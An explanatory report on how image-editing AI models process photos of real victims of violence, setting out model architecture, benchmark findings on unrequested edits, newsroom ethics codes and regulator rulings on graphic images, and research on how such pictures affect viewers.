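# Image generation policy for depictions of real victims of violence

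## What does an image-editing model do with a photo of a real victim?

An image-editing model is an AI model that takes an existing picture and an instruction, usually a sentence in ordinary language, and produces a changed version of the picture. People make more than 3 billion pictures a week with ChatGPT and the image models behind it, some from words alone and some from a photo, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

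People sometimes upload photos of real victims, meaning identifiable people whom violence has killed or injured. A user can ask a model to sharpen such a photo, colour it, remove the blood, put the dead person in a new scene or make the face move. The provider, the company that runs the model, has to decide which of these requests to carry out. It could borrow the rules that news organisations have used for decades for pictures of the dead and injured. Whether those rules would fit depends partly on how the model works, because it processes a photo differently from a camera or a retoucher.

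### How the model makes the new picture

A typical system has three parts. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes them as a language model that can also process images, an autoencoder and a diffusion transformer. The language model turns the request into numbers that represent its meaning. The autoencoder compresses the photo into a much smaller grid of numbers and can turn such a grid back into pixels. The diffusion transformer generates the new picture, working entirely on these small grids.

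Compressing a photo loses some detail. Qwen-Image-2.0 keeps one grid position for each block of 16 by 16 pixels, so a face 64 pixels wide, as it might be in a phone video from across a street, is four positions wide. Each position holds many numbers, and a good autoencoder rebuilds most photos closely, but fine detail is the most likely to be lost. In *WeLM-Image* (2026), a comparable system, the autoencoder's training favours a picture's main structure over small variation between pixels, while a separate encoder captures objects, layout and any writing.

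He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Where to Edit*, set out what happens next. Three sets of numbers go into the diffusion transformer: the encoded instruction, the encoded photo, and a grid for the picture that does not exist yet, which starts as random noise. The instruction and the photo stay fixed throughout, and the noise changes in small steps. At each step the network relates every position in the unfinished picture to every position in the photo and every word of the instruction, and computes from this which way to push the noise:

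d*N*/d*t* = *v*(*T*, *N*, *P*, *t*)

Here *N* is the unfinished new picture, *T* is the instruction, *P* is the photo, *t* is the current point in the process and *v* is the trained network. After the last step, the autoencoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

Nothing in that formula copies the photo. *P* steers the drawing, and the network has been trained to keep areas outside the request looking the same, so they usually come out nearly unchanged. He and colleagues attribute the frequent unwanted changes to the lack of any mechanism that marks where the edit should stop. In their examples, an editor that correctly removed one thing from a scene also moved an elephant, and another successful edit changed the tone of a person's face. Where the photo has clear detail, the model can reproduce it. Where the photo is blurred, dark or blocked, the model must still fill every position, and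 it uses whatever its training makes likely, which can mean adding eyelashes to a face twelve pixels wide.

If the user uploads no photo, *P* drops out. In *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a single system handles both cases. It edits the reference photo if there is one, and otherwise skips the photo-encoding step and draws from words and noise. The difference matters for real victims because, as *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) explains, a model can draw a recognisable person from words only if its training included enough pictures of that person. Otherwise it tends to blend many faces into an indistinct one. Celebrities appear in enough training pictures, but few people who die in a shooting do, unless somebody retrains an open model on a set of their photos. An uploaded photo removes this obstacle, and one good snapshot can be enough to make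 a digital replica, a realistic computer-made likeness of a real person's face, body or voice.

### How this differs from retouching

An image-editing model generates every pixel of the picture it returns, so changes can appear anywhere in it. A retoucher instead selects an area, such as a cheek, and darkens it, leaving every pixel outside the selection as it was. Comparing the original file with the retouched one shows exactly what the retoucher did.

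Several groups have measured how far edits spread beyond the requested area. In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, Ilyosbekov (2026) asked five commercial editing services, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1, to alter the jaw and neck or the nose on computer-generated faces and leave the rest alone. Each instruction listed things to avoid, including skin smoothing and wrinkle removal. The area around the forehead and eyes still changed by a median of 3.1 points of colour difference, compared with 6.6 in the requested area. (*PaintBench*, by Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), cites a rule of thumb that a difference between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance.) The most common failure was general beautification, with smoother skin, whiter teeth and slightly larger eyes. One editor mostly avoided this on the jaw request by returning the face almost unchanged.

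Unrequested changes are proportionally larger when the area to be edited is small. Xu and colleagues gave 11 models simple edits to coloured shapes, each with exactly one right answer. For the largest areas, the models changed roughly one to eight times as many pixels as the edit required. For areas smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, they changed about 50 to 1,400 times as many. The test is strict because even a slight shift in the background counts against the model, and such shifts may be less noticeable in a photograph, but a wound or a distant face often takes up only a small area.

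Models do better with real faces but still make changes that users didn't request. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, used six models to make about a million edits to celebrity portraits and counted, on average, 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. The models made more of these changes to old faces and to the faces of dark-skinned men. They date from 2024 and 2025, so current models probably do better. OpenAI advertised its September 2026 release as better at changing only what the user asked for.

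A user can keep the rest of a photo unchanged by pasting only the edited region back over the original. Ilyosbekov did this by computing each pixel as *x*(1 − *w*) + *ew*, where *x* is the original pixel, *e* the edited one and *w* a weight that runs from 1 inside the region to 0 outside it. Change around the forehead and eyes fell from 3.1 to 0.04. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends the same method to developers for any part of a picture that has to stay identical. Drawing a mask, an outline of the area to edit, is not enough. OpenAI's technical guide for developers, *Image generation*, warns that the model treats the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape.

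None of these studies used photos of injured people. But if models also beautify such photos, a request to brighten a hospital photo could fade bruises without the user asking for it.

### The photo that goes in

Source photos of real victims come in three kinds, and they give the model very different material.

A portrait from before the violence, such as a school picture or a wedding snapshot, is the easiest photo for a model to edit. The face is large, sharp and well lit, which is enough for the model to place the person in another setting. A provider is also least likely to recognise this kind of picture as a photo of a victim. It shows no violence, so software that detects blood won't flag it. Only the person's name, news coverage or the wording of the request connects them with a killing.

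A picture of the event comes from a bystander's phone, a security camera or an officer's body camera. The victim may be small, moving and half hidden, with an attacker and other people in the frame. People argue over pictures like this because they want to know what happened, but the camera often failed to record the details they most want, such as what somebody was holding. The model therefore has to invent the most in the parts of the picture that viewers examine most closely.

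A picture of the body or the injured person is usually graphic (it shows wounds, blood, a dead body or the moment of killing). Software can detect such an image more easily than a portrait's connection with a crime. But a filter that blocks every graphic upload also blocks the relative or journalist who wants to hide the wound before anyone else sees the picture. An event picture that shows a body raises the difficulties of both kinds of picture.

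### What the user asks for

Requests sort into six kinds of edit. They differ in how much of the result comes from the model.

| Edit | What the user wants | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | A blurred, dark or tiny picture made sharper or clearer | The missing detail, often facial features |
| Restoration or colouring | Scratches and tears repaired, colour added to a black-and-white print | The lost patches; every hue |
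| Concealment | A face or wound blurred or covered | Very little, if the rest of the photo stays as it was |
| Altered content | An injury, object, gesture or expression added, removed or changed | The changed thing, and whatever lay behind it |
| Insertion into a new scene | The person placed somewhere else, perhaps with other people | Everything except the likeness |
| Animation | A still photo turned into a moving clip | Every frame after the opening one |

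Engineers classify edits differently. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 basic operations, including "image repair", which covers removing blur and watermarks, and "portrait enhancement", which means cosmetic work such as refining the skin or adjusting make-up. A user who types "enhance this" over a victim's face could therefore get sharpening, cosmetic changes or both. Here, as in the table, enhancement means only an edit meant to make a picture sharper or clearer, in which the model invents the missing detail. Users did this to pictures of the Minneapolis shootings of January 2026. Models are also relatively weak at repair. When Zang and colleagues had experts rate ten open systems from 1 to 5, the best score for image repair was 3.77, against 4.41 for changing text in a picture. They warned that research was putting the meaning of an edit ahead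 of fidelity to the image.

Blurring a wound counts as concealment, because viewers can see that something is underneath. Painting clean skin over the wound hides it just as well but leaves no sign of the edit, so it belongs under altered content, even if the motive is kind. Models are also comparatively good at removal. In tests by Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 50.6 out of 100 on removing a shape and 16.3 across all tasks.

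Inserting a person from a photo into a new scene is an ordinary commercial feature. OpenAI's guide for GPT-Image-2.6 includes a recipe for it, which advises users to specify the person's gaze and framing and to state which facial features must not change. The better a model preserves a face, the more convincing the invented scene around it becomes. Animating a photo requires even more invention, since even a short clip consists mostly of moments that no camera recorded. A cartoon loop in the same guide, generated from a text description, has nine frames in 1.8 seconds. If a dead man's photo were animated at the same length and frame rate, one frame would be real and eight would be invented.

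### Who decides, and about what

The user chooses the photo and writes the instruction. The provider decides whether the model runs and whether the user sees the result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safeguards on the request, the uploaded picture and the finished picture. A platform such as YouTube, TikTok or X decides whether a posted picture stays up and with what label. A newsroom decides whether to publish the picture, and is sometimes the user too, as when a journalist asks a model to blur a face.

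Eight of the 11 models that Xu and colleagues tested have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machine. The provider of such a model decides what to allow only once, when it releases the model, and nobody checks individual requests.

A newsroom and a provider also make different decisions, because the newsroom's photo already exists and the provider's picture does not. A photo editor weighs the public interest in knowing what the camera recorded against the harm of showing it, and a decision not to publish keeps that record from readers. If a provider refuses a request, the user still has the photo. That makes the public-interest argument much weaker, since people can hardly learn what happened from details that a model made up. Concealment is the clearest exception, because covering a wound can let a newsroom publish a real photograph that it would otherwise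 hold back.

The newsroom's editors also know far more than the provider, including the caption, the page and the date. They can phone the family or the photographer, and they can wait a day. The provider has only the photo and the user's prompt, and OpenAI's systems handle 3 billion pictures a week, or about 5,000 a second. Those systems cannot determine from a portrait that the person in it was murdered, or whether the user is the victim's mother or a stranger who means to torment her.

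The provider also cannot see where the picture will go. Bariach and colleagues separate generating a likeness from distributing it, and they argue that most harms arise only with distribution, because the person who made the picture knows that it is artificial. If they are right, a provider that refuses a request is guessing what somebody will do later, and it will sometimes turn away a grieving relative who wanted the picture for a bedroom wall. The practical argument for deciding at that point anyway is that the provider cannot control where the file goes once the user has it. The provider also cannot say, as a newspaper can, that it only showed what was already there.

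## What rules do newsrooms follow for pictures of the dead and injured?

Newsrooms have two kinds of rule for pictures of victims. The first requires editors to weigh the good of publishing a photograph against the harm. The second forbids changing the photograph and leaves far less to judgment. Most of these rules are older than image-editing models. They cover accidents and disasters as well as violence, since a newly bereaved family is in much the same position in each case.

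### The written codes

The best-known American rule on photographing grief comes from the National Press Photographers Association (NPPA). Under its code, photographers should treat all subjects with dignity, show compassion to victims of crime or tragedy, and intrude on private grief "only when the public has an overriding and justifiable need to see". On a strict reading, the word "see" rules out the intrusion when a written account would inform readers just as well.

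The NPPA expects people who enter its photography contest to follow the code, but it has no power over newspapers. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American body with some 4,000 members, has no such power either. Its code covers reporters and editors as well as photographers. Ethics and Journalism's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* (2026) describes the SPJ code as something for newsrooms to consult or adapt, and says that many hundreds, often smaller ones, have done so.

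In October 2026, members of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) approved the first revision of its Code of Ethics in 12 years, with 93% in favour. According to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026), the code's four principles stayed the same. Journalists should seek the truth and report it, minimize harm, act independently, and be accountable and transparent. The changes concern machine-generated content, verification and the treatment of potentially harmful or hateful material, among other things.

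The society's previous code, posted online as SPJ's *Code* (2024), already covered most of what an editor needs to judge a graphic image. Journalists were expected to "balance the public's need for information against potential harm or discomfort", to avoid pandering to lurid curiosity even if others did, and to consider how widely a published item would spread and how long it would last. They were also expected never to distort visual information deliberately and to label re-enactments.

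The SPJ committee chose a general rule on AI. Its August 2026 draft made journalists responsible for their work whatever tools they used, and added that technology was no excuse for inaccuracy or unfairness. Noveck (2026), in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, reported that the draft also dealt with fabricated images but did not mention AI by name. According to CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), the committee feared that the term would date the code, and it did not want to ban tools that some employers require reporters to use. The drawback is that the draft doesn't specifically tell editors whether a model may sharpen a victim's face.

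British newspapers work under a firmer system. Most large publishers have signed a contract with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which hears complaints, can order a paper to print a correction or a ruling against it, and in extreme cases can fine it. IPSO applies the Editors' Code of Practice, which editors and lay members write together. *The Editors' Codebook* (2026), by the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, contains the full text and explains how IPSO has interpreted it.

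Clause 4 of that code, on grief and shock, requires reporters to make their approaches "with sympathy and discretion" and editors to handle publication sensitively. It does not restrict reports of court proceedings. Several other clauses, including those on privacy, children and hospitals, allow exceptions in the public interest, but Clause 4 does not. An editor therefore cannot use a story's importance to excuse insensitive handling, although importance helps to decide what handling is sensitive. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee says in its chapter on the clause, *Intrusion into grief or shock*, that the rule does not stop newspapers from publishing sensitive material or oblige them to get everyone's consent.

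Broadcasters follow other rules. The previous edition of the BBC's Editorial Guidelines, quoted in Duncan's *The ethics Trauma for journalists* (2019), required staff to justify any intrusion into private life without consent by showing that the public interest outweighed it. A new edition took effect in September 2025. All British broadcasters are also subject to the Broadcasting Code of the regulator Ofcom. Duncan advises freelancers to follow the system of whichever sector has hired them, so the same photographer may work under different rules from week to week.

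The Associated Press (AP) and Reuters, the two largest English-language news agencies, sell pictures to thousands of newsrooms. The agencies choose which pictures to make available, and each client chooses which to print. Reuters captions its most distressing pictures with a warning to editors that they show injury or death. The agencies' strictest published rules deal with alteration, because a doctored agency photo can appear in hundreds of newspapers before anybody notices.

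### How an editor decides

None of these codes sets out a procedure. NPPA's *Code of Ethics*, an older version of the photographers' rules, ended with the statement that no code can prejudge every situation. But together the codes and IPSO's rulings imply a series of questions, and the order matters because some answers make the later questions unnecessary.

Newsrooms first check whether the picture is authentic. Clause 1 of the Editors' Code obliges the press to take care not to publish "inaccurate, misleading or distorted information or images". The picture desk finds out who took the photo, when and where, and compares it with other footage of the scene. A genuine photo of last year's bombing is still misleading if the caption presents it as today's. After the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, IPSO told reporters covering major incidents to take particular care to separate claims from facts.

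The editor then asks whether readers need the picture to understand the event. The family of Tony Carroll, a pedestrian hit by a police car on its way to an emergency, complained to IPSO after Mail Online published security-camera footage of the moments before the collision. IPSO rejected the complaint, partly because the footage helped readers understand how the police had come to hit a member of the public.

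A newspaper fares worse with IPSO if it gives no reason for publishing graphic detail. In a case about words rather than pictures, the website Aberdeenlive described a rape victim's physical reaction to the attack in its report of the trial. IPSO accepted that such detail could sometimes be justified, but found a breach because the publisher had neither offered a justification nor shown that it had considered the matter. An editor with a graphic photo should therefore settle on the reason for using it before publication and be able to give that reason later.

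For some victims, the rules depend on whether people can recognise them. The Editors' Code forbids newspapers to identify a victim of sexual assault unless they have adequate justification and the law allows it, and it asks for particular regard for children who are victims of crime. Hiding victims' faces may not stop people recognising them. The Derby Telegraph photographed an 11-year-old girl lying on the pavement outside a school after a car had apparently knocked her down. It pixelated her face but left the other people in the picture visible, unaware that the girl in school uniform beside her was her sister, also 11. Anyone who knew the sister could work out who the injured girl was.

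The paper that published the Derby picture also failed to establish who the girl was or whether her parents had heard about the accident, though it had called the ambulance service to ask how serious her injury was. IPSO upheld the mother's complaint because the photograph distressed the family and risked breaking the news to friends and relatives. IPSO has been just as strict about text. The Lincolnshire Echo reported a woman's death in a terrorist attack in Tunisia after waiting several hours and consulting several confidential sources, who said the family knew. The family was still waiting for official confirmation, and IPSO found that the paper had not taken enough care.

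Ofcom has a similar rule for broadcasters, who should not identify someone who has died until the next of kin clearly know, unless the broadcaster has a strong justification. Once the immediate family knows, a British newspaper may report the death even if the family would prefer it not to, though it should consider their wishes when deciding how to handle the story.

If a picture has passed these tests, the editor looks for a less graphic frame that would work just as well. Mail Online faded out the Carroll footage a fraction of a second before the impact. The family thought this was far too close, but IPSO accepted the fade-out as evidence of sensitive handling.

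In another case, the family of Paul Tam, who died after a robber stabbed him in San Francisco, complained that Mail Online and Express.co.uk had published video of the attack the day after his death. IPSO rejected that complaint too, noting that the video was grainy, silent and filmed from far away, and that it did not demean Tam. Police had released it to find the attackers and had warned the family beforehand. The poor quality of the footage counted in the publishers' favour, which matters for image models because users now ask them to sharpen this kind of picture.

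Editors next decide where to place the picture. The same photo can run across a front page, small on an inside page, or behind a link. In the Tam ruling, IPSO took into account that the video accompanied a straight news report. The choice is harder online because the site's software may copy the lead picture to the home page, a phone alert and a social media post, where people see it without the article. The SPJ's 2014 code called for special care with previews and promotion for much the same reason, though its concern was accuracy.

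Finally, newsrooms decide whether to add a warning. A warning lets readers look away, whether or not it reduces the distress of those who look. But it works only if it comes before the picture, so a printed front page cannot really have one.

### The photograph from the Rio Grande

On 23 June 2019 Óscar Alberto Martínez Ramírez, a 25-year-old man from El Salvador, and his daughter Valeria, who was not yet two, drowned while trying to cross the Rio Grande from Matamoros in Mexico to Texas. The next day the Mexican journalist Julia Le Duc photographed their bodies lying face down in shallow water at the river's edge, with the girl tucked inside her father's T-shirt and her arm around his neck. The newspaper *La Jornada* published the picture, the AP distributed it, and *The New York Times* put it on its front page. Newsrooms faced the same questions about publishing it as they would after a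 killing, although nobody had attacked the two.

The photo was easy to authenticate because a named journalist had taken it at a known place, and the dead man's wife, who had survived, could identify both victims. There was also less risk than usual that relatives would learn of the deaths from the picture, since she had watched the drowning. The picture hid both faces, but this gave little anonymity because the reports named the father and daughter.

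The main dispute was over whether the photo was necessary. Editors who ran it argued that it conveyed the human toll of the crossing to readers in a way that figures had not. The US Border Patrol had counted 283 deaths along the border in the 2018 fiscal year, but few of them had reached a front page. The photo was also relevant to a political dispute at the time, because the family had reportedly hoped to ask for asylum and the US government was limiting how many people could do so each day at official crossings. *The New York Times* published an article explaining why it had used the photo.

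Critics, including advocates for immigrants, argued that the picture turned two people into a symbol. A newspaper could have run the same report with one of the existing photos of the pair alive. Some also doubted that the same editors would have put a photo of a drowned American father and toddler on the front page.

The first criticism is hard to answer using the codes' own standards. A family snapshot would have shown readers who had died, and the text could have told them how. Only Le Duc's photo conveyed the position of the bodies, which showed that the father had tried to keep hold of the child. Whether the public needed to see that depends on whether an editor's duty is only to inform readers or also to move them, and the codes do not settle this. The SPJ's warning against lurid curiosity does not help much either, because neither side thought the photo was lurid.

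The front page made the picture unavoidable for anyone who passed a newsstand, including children, which is what its defenders wanted. An editor who doubted the need could have put it on an inside page and shown online readers a warning first. The steps do not produce a single right answer here, but they narrow the disagreement to what only this picture could convey and how many people had to see it.

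### The ban on changing the picture

If the same editors had painted out the child's arm to make the photo easier to look at, they would have broken a different rule. Under the older NPPA code, it was wrong "to alter the content of a photograph in any way" that deceives the public, whether on a computer or in the darkroom. *Photo Ethics*, teaching material from the City University of New York's journalism school, reproduces the NPPA's statement that altering a photo's editorial content breaches its standards.

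The agencies apply this principle by listing which edits they allow. The AP's published standards forbid staff to add anything to a photograph or remove anything from it. Photographers may crop, make minor adjustments to tone and colour, and clean up sensor dust or scratches on scanned negatives. They may not remove red-eye, blur a background or change colours so much that the scene looks different. Reuters' similar guidance for photographers allows modest corrections and forbids additions, deletions and selective sharpening. It permits the cloning tool, which copies one part of a picture over another, only for removing dust.

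Editors have punished breaches severely, even when the altered picture showed a real event. In 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* dismissed the photographer Brian Walski for combining two frames of a British soldier and Iraqi civilians, taken moments apart, to make a better composition. In 2006 Reuters found that the freelance photographer Adnan Hajj had used cloning to thicken the smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air strike. It stopped working with Hajj and withdrew all 920 pictures it had from him, because it could no longer vouch for any of them.

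The motive for editing a picture makes little difference to the agencies. In March 2024 the AP, Reuters and other agencies told clients to stop using a portrait that Kensington Palace had issued of the Princess of Wales with her children, after they noticed that part of a child's sleeve did not line up. The princess said she had experimented with editing. The changes did readers no harm, but an agency that allows harmless changes has to judge which ones are harmless, and its clients have to trust that judgment.

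The ban on altering news photographs is hardest to follow with pictures of victims, because the motive for changing them is often kind. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, newspapers around the world used a photograph of wounded passengers beside the tracks, with part of a severed limb in the foreground. Several British papers digitally removed the limb, and *The Guardian* changed its colour from red to grey. In 2013 the New York *Daily News* altered a front-page photo of the Boston Marathon bombing to hide a woman's leg wound. The paper said it had done so out of sensitivity to victims and their families, and that other media should have been as considerate.

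Photographers objected to both edits. An editor who thinks a wound is too gruesome to show can crop it out, choose another frame, run the picture small or leave the picture out. None of these falsifies what the camera recorded. A crop excludes part of the scene, but readers know that every photo has edges. Painting over the wound gives readers a false account of the injury without telling them. The *Daily News* could have spared its readers and the woman by using a different photo instead of altering this one.

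Newsrooms disagree about blurring or pixelating faces. The Derby Telegraph pixelated the injured girl's face, and IPSO objected that this did not go far enough. The AP's standards forbid staff to obscure a face in a photograph with any editing tool. Visible pixelation doesn't deceive readers, and it may be the only way to print a useful picture without exposing a child. But the AP supplies pictures as records for others to use, and if it covered a face, its clients could not check who was there. A newspaper that wants to blur the face can do so in its own copy.

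### What newsrooms say about AI images

The agencies could apply their existing principles to generative AI. In August 2023 guidance, the AP told staff not to use generative AI to add or remove elements in photos, video or audio, and not to transmit AI-generated images that they suspected or knew to be false depictions of reality. As an exception, the AP may distribute an AI image that is itself the subject of a news story if the caption clearly labels it. This lets a newsroom report on a fake image of a killing, but publishing the image also spreads it a little further.

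Enhancement is harder to judge than invention, because photographers have always sharpened pictures and may see an AI sharpener as a better version of the same tool. World Press Photo is the Amsterdam foundation that runs the best-known international contest for news photography. Its contest rules from 2024 allow AI-assisted functions, such as noise reduction, that don't add new information or remove what the camera captured. The rules ban AI enlargement tools, naming Adobe's Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI, because such tools use generative models that add detail when they enlarge and sharpen a picture.

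This test depends on where the detail came from, so it suits image-editing models, which invent whatever a blurred photo lacks. Conventional sharpening only exaggerates differences between existing pixels. The boundary is not always clear, though, because an AI noise filter also has to guess what lay under the grain. World Press Photo deals with this by asking whether the change to the picture as a whole is significant, which requires judgment.

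Smaller newsrooms often have no standards department to work through such distinctions. In 2024 the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, published a starter kit to help them write their own AI policies. It added material on visual journalism in June 2025 because it had heard over the previous year that editorial guidelines did little to help picture desks understand what they were allowed to do (Poynter, 2025).

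The academic study *Balancing truth and compassion* compared the codes of the NPPA, World Press Photo, the SPJ, Reuters and the AP. It found that all of them are strong on accuracy and the ban on manipulation but do not deal fully with human dignity, cultural sensitivity or AI. This fits the photographers' codes. The agencies list forbidden Photoshop tools by name, while the NPPA covers "respect and dignity" in one sentence without examples. The finding fits the British system less well, because decades of complaints have done much to define what "sensitively" means.

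### Whose dead do newspapers show?

The essayist Susan Sontag raised the same doubt long before critics of the Rio Grande photo did. In *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003), she observed that the more remote the place, the more likely Western newspapers were to show the faces of its dead. If she is right, editors in New York or London apply their tests of need and dignity less strictly to people far away than to people nearby.

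There is some evidence that newspapers are reluctant to show their own country's dead and wounded. In 2005 the *Los Angeles Times* reviewed six months of Iraq war coverage in six large American newspapers and two news magazines, a period in which 559 Americans and Western allies died in Iraq. The publications printed almost no photographs of dead Americans from the war zone, and only 44 of wounded Westerners, though thousands had been wounded. The review did not compare these figures with those for Iraqis, so it doesn't show whether the publications were more willing to print pictures of Iraqi casualties.

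In January 2019, gunmen killed 21 people at a hotel and office complex in Nairobi, and *The New York Times* illustrated its report with an AP photo of dead men slumped over café tables. Kenyans protested in large numbers online, many of them asking whether the paper would have shown American victims in this way, and the Media Council of Kenya demanded that it remove the picture. *The New York Times* replied that it wanted to show readers clearly how horrific such an attack is. That reason addresses whether the picture was needed, but not whether the paper would treat American victims the same way.

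Race, as well as distance, can affect which deaths newsrooms show. In 2020, after American television had repeatedly shown a police officer killing George Floyd, the journalism scholar Allissa Richardson argued that news organisations show the deaths of Black Americans on video far more readily than those of white Americans. Richardson wanted viewers to approach such footage as solemnly as they would photographs of lynchings, and not to replay it casually.

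One reply from editors is that part of the difference comes from access. The US military controlled where photographers could go in Iraq, and from 1991 to 2009 the Pentagon barred the press from photographing coffins arriving at Dover Air Force Base. Access helps explain the difference for the war dead, but not for the Nairobi picture, because photographers do reach the scenes of American shootings.

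Another reply is that a local paper's readers include the victim's family and neighbours, so a graphic photo of a local victim does more harm than one of a foreign victim. This was a reasonable argument when people read a newspaper only where it was delivered. But Kenyans saw the Nairobi photo on their phones within hours, while some families were still looking for relatives. Editors who rely on the argument now would have to show that a foreign victim's relatives are unlikely to see the picture, and for any large news site they cannot.

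The most serious defence of showing the foreign dead more plainly than the dead at home is that readers will otherwise ignore distant suffering, and that hiding foreign deaths would be the greater insult. The editors who published the Rio Grande photo relied on a version of this argument. It is persuasive where the picture bears on something the readers' own government is doing, as it did at the US border. It is weaker for a terrorist attack abroad, where readers already believe that the killing was terrible and can do little about it. It also does not explain why newspapers should treat shootings at home differently, when readers can vote on how their government responds.

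The codes give editors only a little help here. In its 2014 code, the SPJ asked journalists to consider cultural differences in how they treat people, and in the August 2026 draft of a replacement it told them to "counter the unfair marginalization of those with less power". The British system is particularly weak on this point because most of its case law on grief comes from complaints. The families of Paul Tam and Tony Carroll knew of the regulator and wrote to it, and Lincolnshire Police complained for the family of the woman killed in Tunisia. A family in Gaza or Sudan is far less likely to complain, so IPSO has fewer occasions to decide what counts as sensitive handling of their dead.

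## What do pictures of victims do to the people who see them?

Editors deciding whether to print a graphic photo weigh how it could move the public against how it could hurt viewers and the victim's relatives. The evidence for harm is stronger. In experiments, graphic news footage upsets people in the short term, and large surveys suggest, but do not prove, that the distress can last. The evidence that pictures move people to act comes mostly from a few exceptional photographs, especially one taken on a Turkish beach in September 2015.

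### The photo of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015 Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler, drowned off the Turkish coast as his family tried to cross to Greece. A photo of his body, lying face down on the beach, reached more than 20 million people on social media, and newspapers around the world put it on their front pages the next day. By then the war in Syria had killed at least 250,000 people.

In a 2017 paper, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues measured the response to the photo through Google searches and donations. Searches for "Syria" and "refugees" rose sharply within days, then fell over the following weeks but stayed above their August level. The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees on 4 August, so its records covered the month before the photo and the three months after it. The fund took in an average of 34,284 kronor a day (about $4,000) in the week before the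 photo and 1,908,437 kronor a day in the week after, about 55 times as much. The number of gifts rose more than a hundredfold.

The surge in donations after the photo faded quickly. Donations averaged 404,626 kronor a day in the second week and 57,990 by the sixth, which was not statistically different from the week before the photo, although refugees were still arriving in Sweden in large numbers. Monthly giving lasted longer. In September 1,061 people signed up for monthly donations, compared with 106 in August, and almost all of them were still giving in January 2016.

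These figures record what people did, which is better evidence than what they say they would do. But they come from one charity in one country, and there was no comparison group of people who hadn't seen the photo. Other news probably explains part of the rise. On 27 August the Austrian police found 71 dead migrants in an abandoned lorry, and on 5 September Germany and Austria let in thousands of people stranded in Hungary. Still, it's hard to believe that this news alone multiplied donations by 55 within a week.

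A bigger problem is that the researchers chose this photo because the world had already reacted to it. Many other pictures of dead or endangered Syrian children appeared before and after, and Slovic and colleagues acknowledged that the later ones seemed to change little. Their study therefore shows that a single photograph can set off a surge in donations, but not how often that happens, which is what an editor deciding whether to publish a new picture needs to know.

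Evidence from other countries has a similar weakness. In Canada, where citizens can sponsor refugees privately, a survey cited in *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* found that 83% of sponsors were "very" or "somewhat" influenced by Kurdi's death. But the survey covered only sponsors, so it missed people who saw the photo and did nothing. *When neoliberals become activists* (2025) cites research in which people who had tweeted about the death were still expressing solidarity online ten weeks later, though they may already have cared more about refugees than other people did.

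### Do graphic pictures make people help?

The Kurdi photo shows a dead child but no blood. Redmond (2019), in *The Role of Graphic Sounds and Images of a Mass Violence Event*, tested the effects of more explicit footage by randomly assigning 321 students to one of four sets of news clips about recent mass violence. The clips contained graphic video with sound, graphic video alone, graphic sound alone, or only commentators talking. Students who saw graphic video expressed stronger intentions to help than those who watched the commentators, but the groups did not differ in giving money to charity.

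Holman, Garfin and Silver (2024) reviewed the wider research in *It matters what you see* and concluded that no rigorous evidence shows that graphic images lead people to help others. That is a little harsh, since the Swedish donors did help. But nobody has reproduced such an effect under controlled conditions, and Redmond's experiment suggests that people who feel moved often don't act.

One explanation is that people give when they believe they can make a difference. In experiments from 2015, summarised by the University of Florida's Real Good Center, Slovic and two colleagues showed potential donors photographs of children, with captions stating which ones a charity could help. Pictures of children the charity could not help made donors feel less effective. A murdered person cannot be helped either, but the Swedes who saw Kurdi's photo could still help other refugees through a fund that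 was already open. Most news photos of a killing come with no similar way to help.

A picture does not always move people in the direction the editor hopes. According to *Mindfulness and media-driven prosociality* (2025), photographs of war casualties tend to increase opposition to war. But one experiment covered in Holman and colleagues' review used footage of a mass execution by the Islamic State group to study anger and disgust, which can strengthen demands for government action. Leaders of both Hamas and the Israeli military have acknowledged spreading graphic images to win support.

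A picture can also serve the public interest by recording what happened. Holman and colleagues, who generally urge people to look at fewer graphic images, make an exception for the video of George Floyd's murder because it helped hold the police officers responsible. That benefit depends on the footage being genuine, and would have existed even if the video had moved few viewers.

### Distress after graphic coverage

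Much of the research on harm comes from a group at the University of California, Irvine, around the psychologist Roxane Cohen Silver and the health researcher E. Alison Holman. They survey a large sample of Americans soon after an attack and survey the same people again months or years later. For *Mental- and physical-health effects of acute exposure to media images* (2013), they surveyed 2,189 people within three weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 1,322 of them again as the Iraq War began. Those who had watched more television coverage early on reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and more new physical illnesses, two to three years later.

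The group asked more detailed questions after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which killed three people and injured more than 260. For *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (2014), Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 adults two to four weeks after the attack. Respondents estimated how many hours a day they had spent on coverage of the bombing in the week after it, and rated how often they had experienced each of 30 symptoms, such as feeling on edge or avoiding thoughts of the attack.

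Total scores could range from 30 to 180 and averaged 43. People who spent six or more hours a day on the coverage scored about 16 points higher than people who spent less than an hour and a half. That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, income and other background factors, earlier diagnoses of anxiety or depression, and direct exposure to the bombing. The heavy viewers' odds of severe symptoms were 9.6 times as high as the light viewers'. Most people, including most heavy viewers, coped, and only about 4.5% of the sample had severe symptoms, which makes the estimate imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 24.4).

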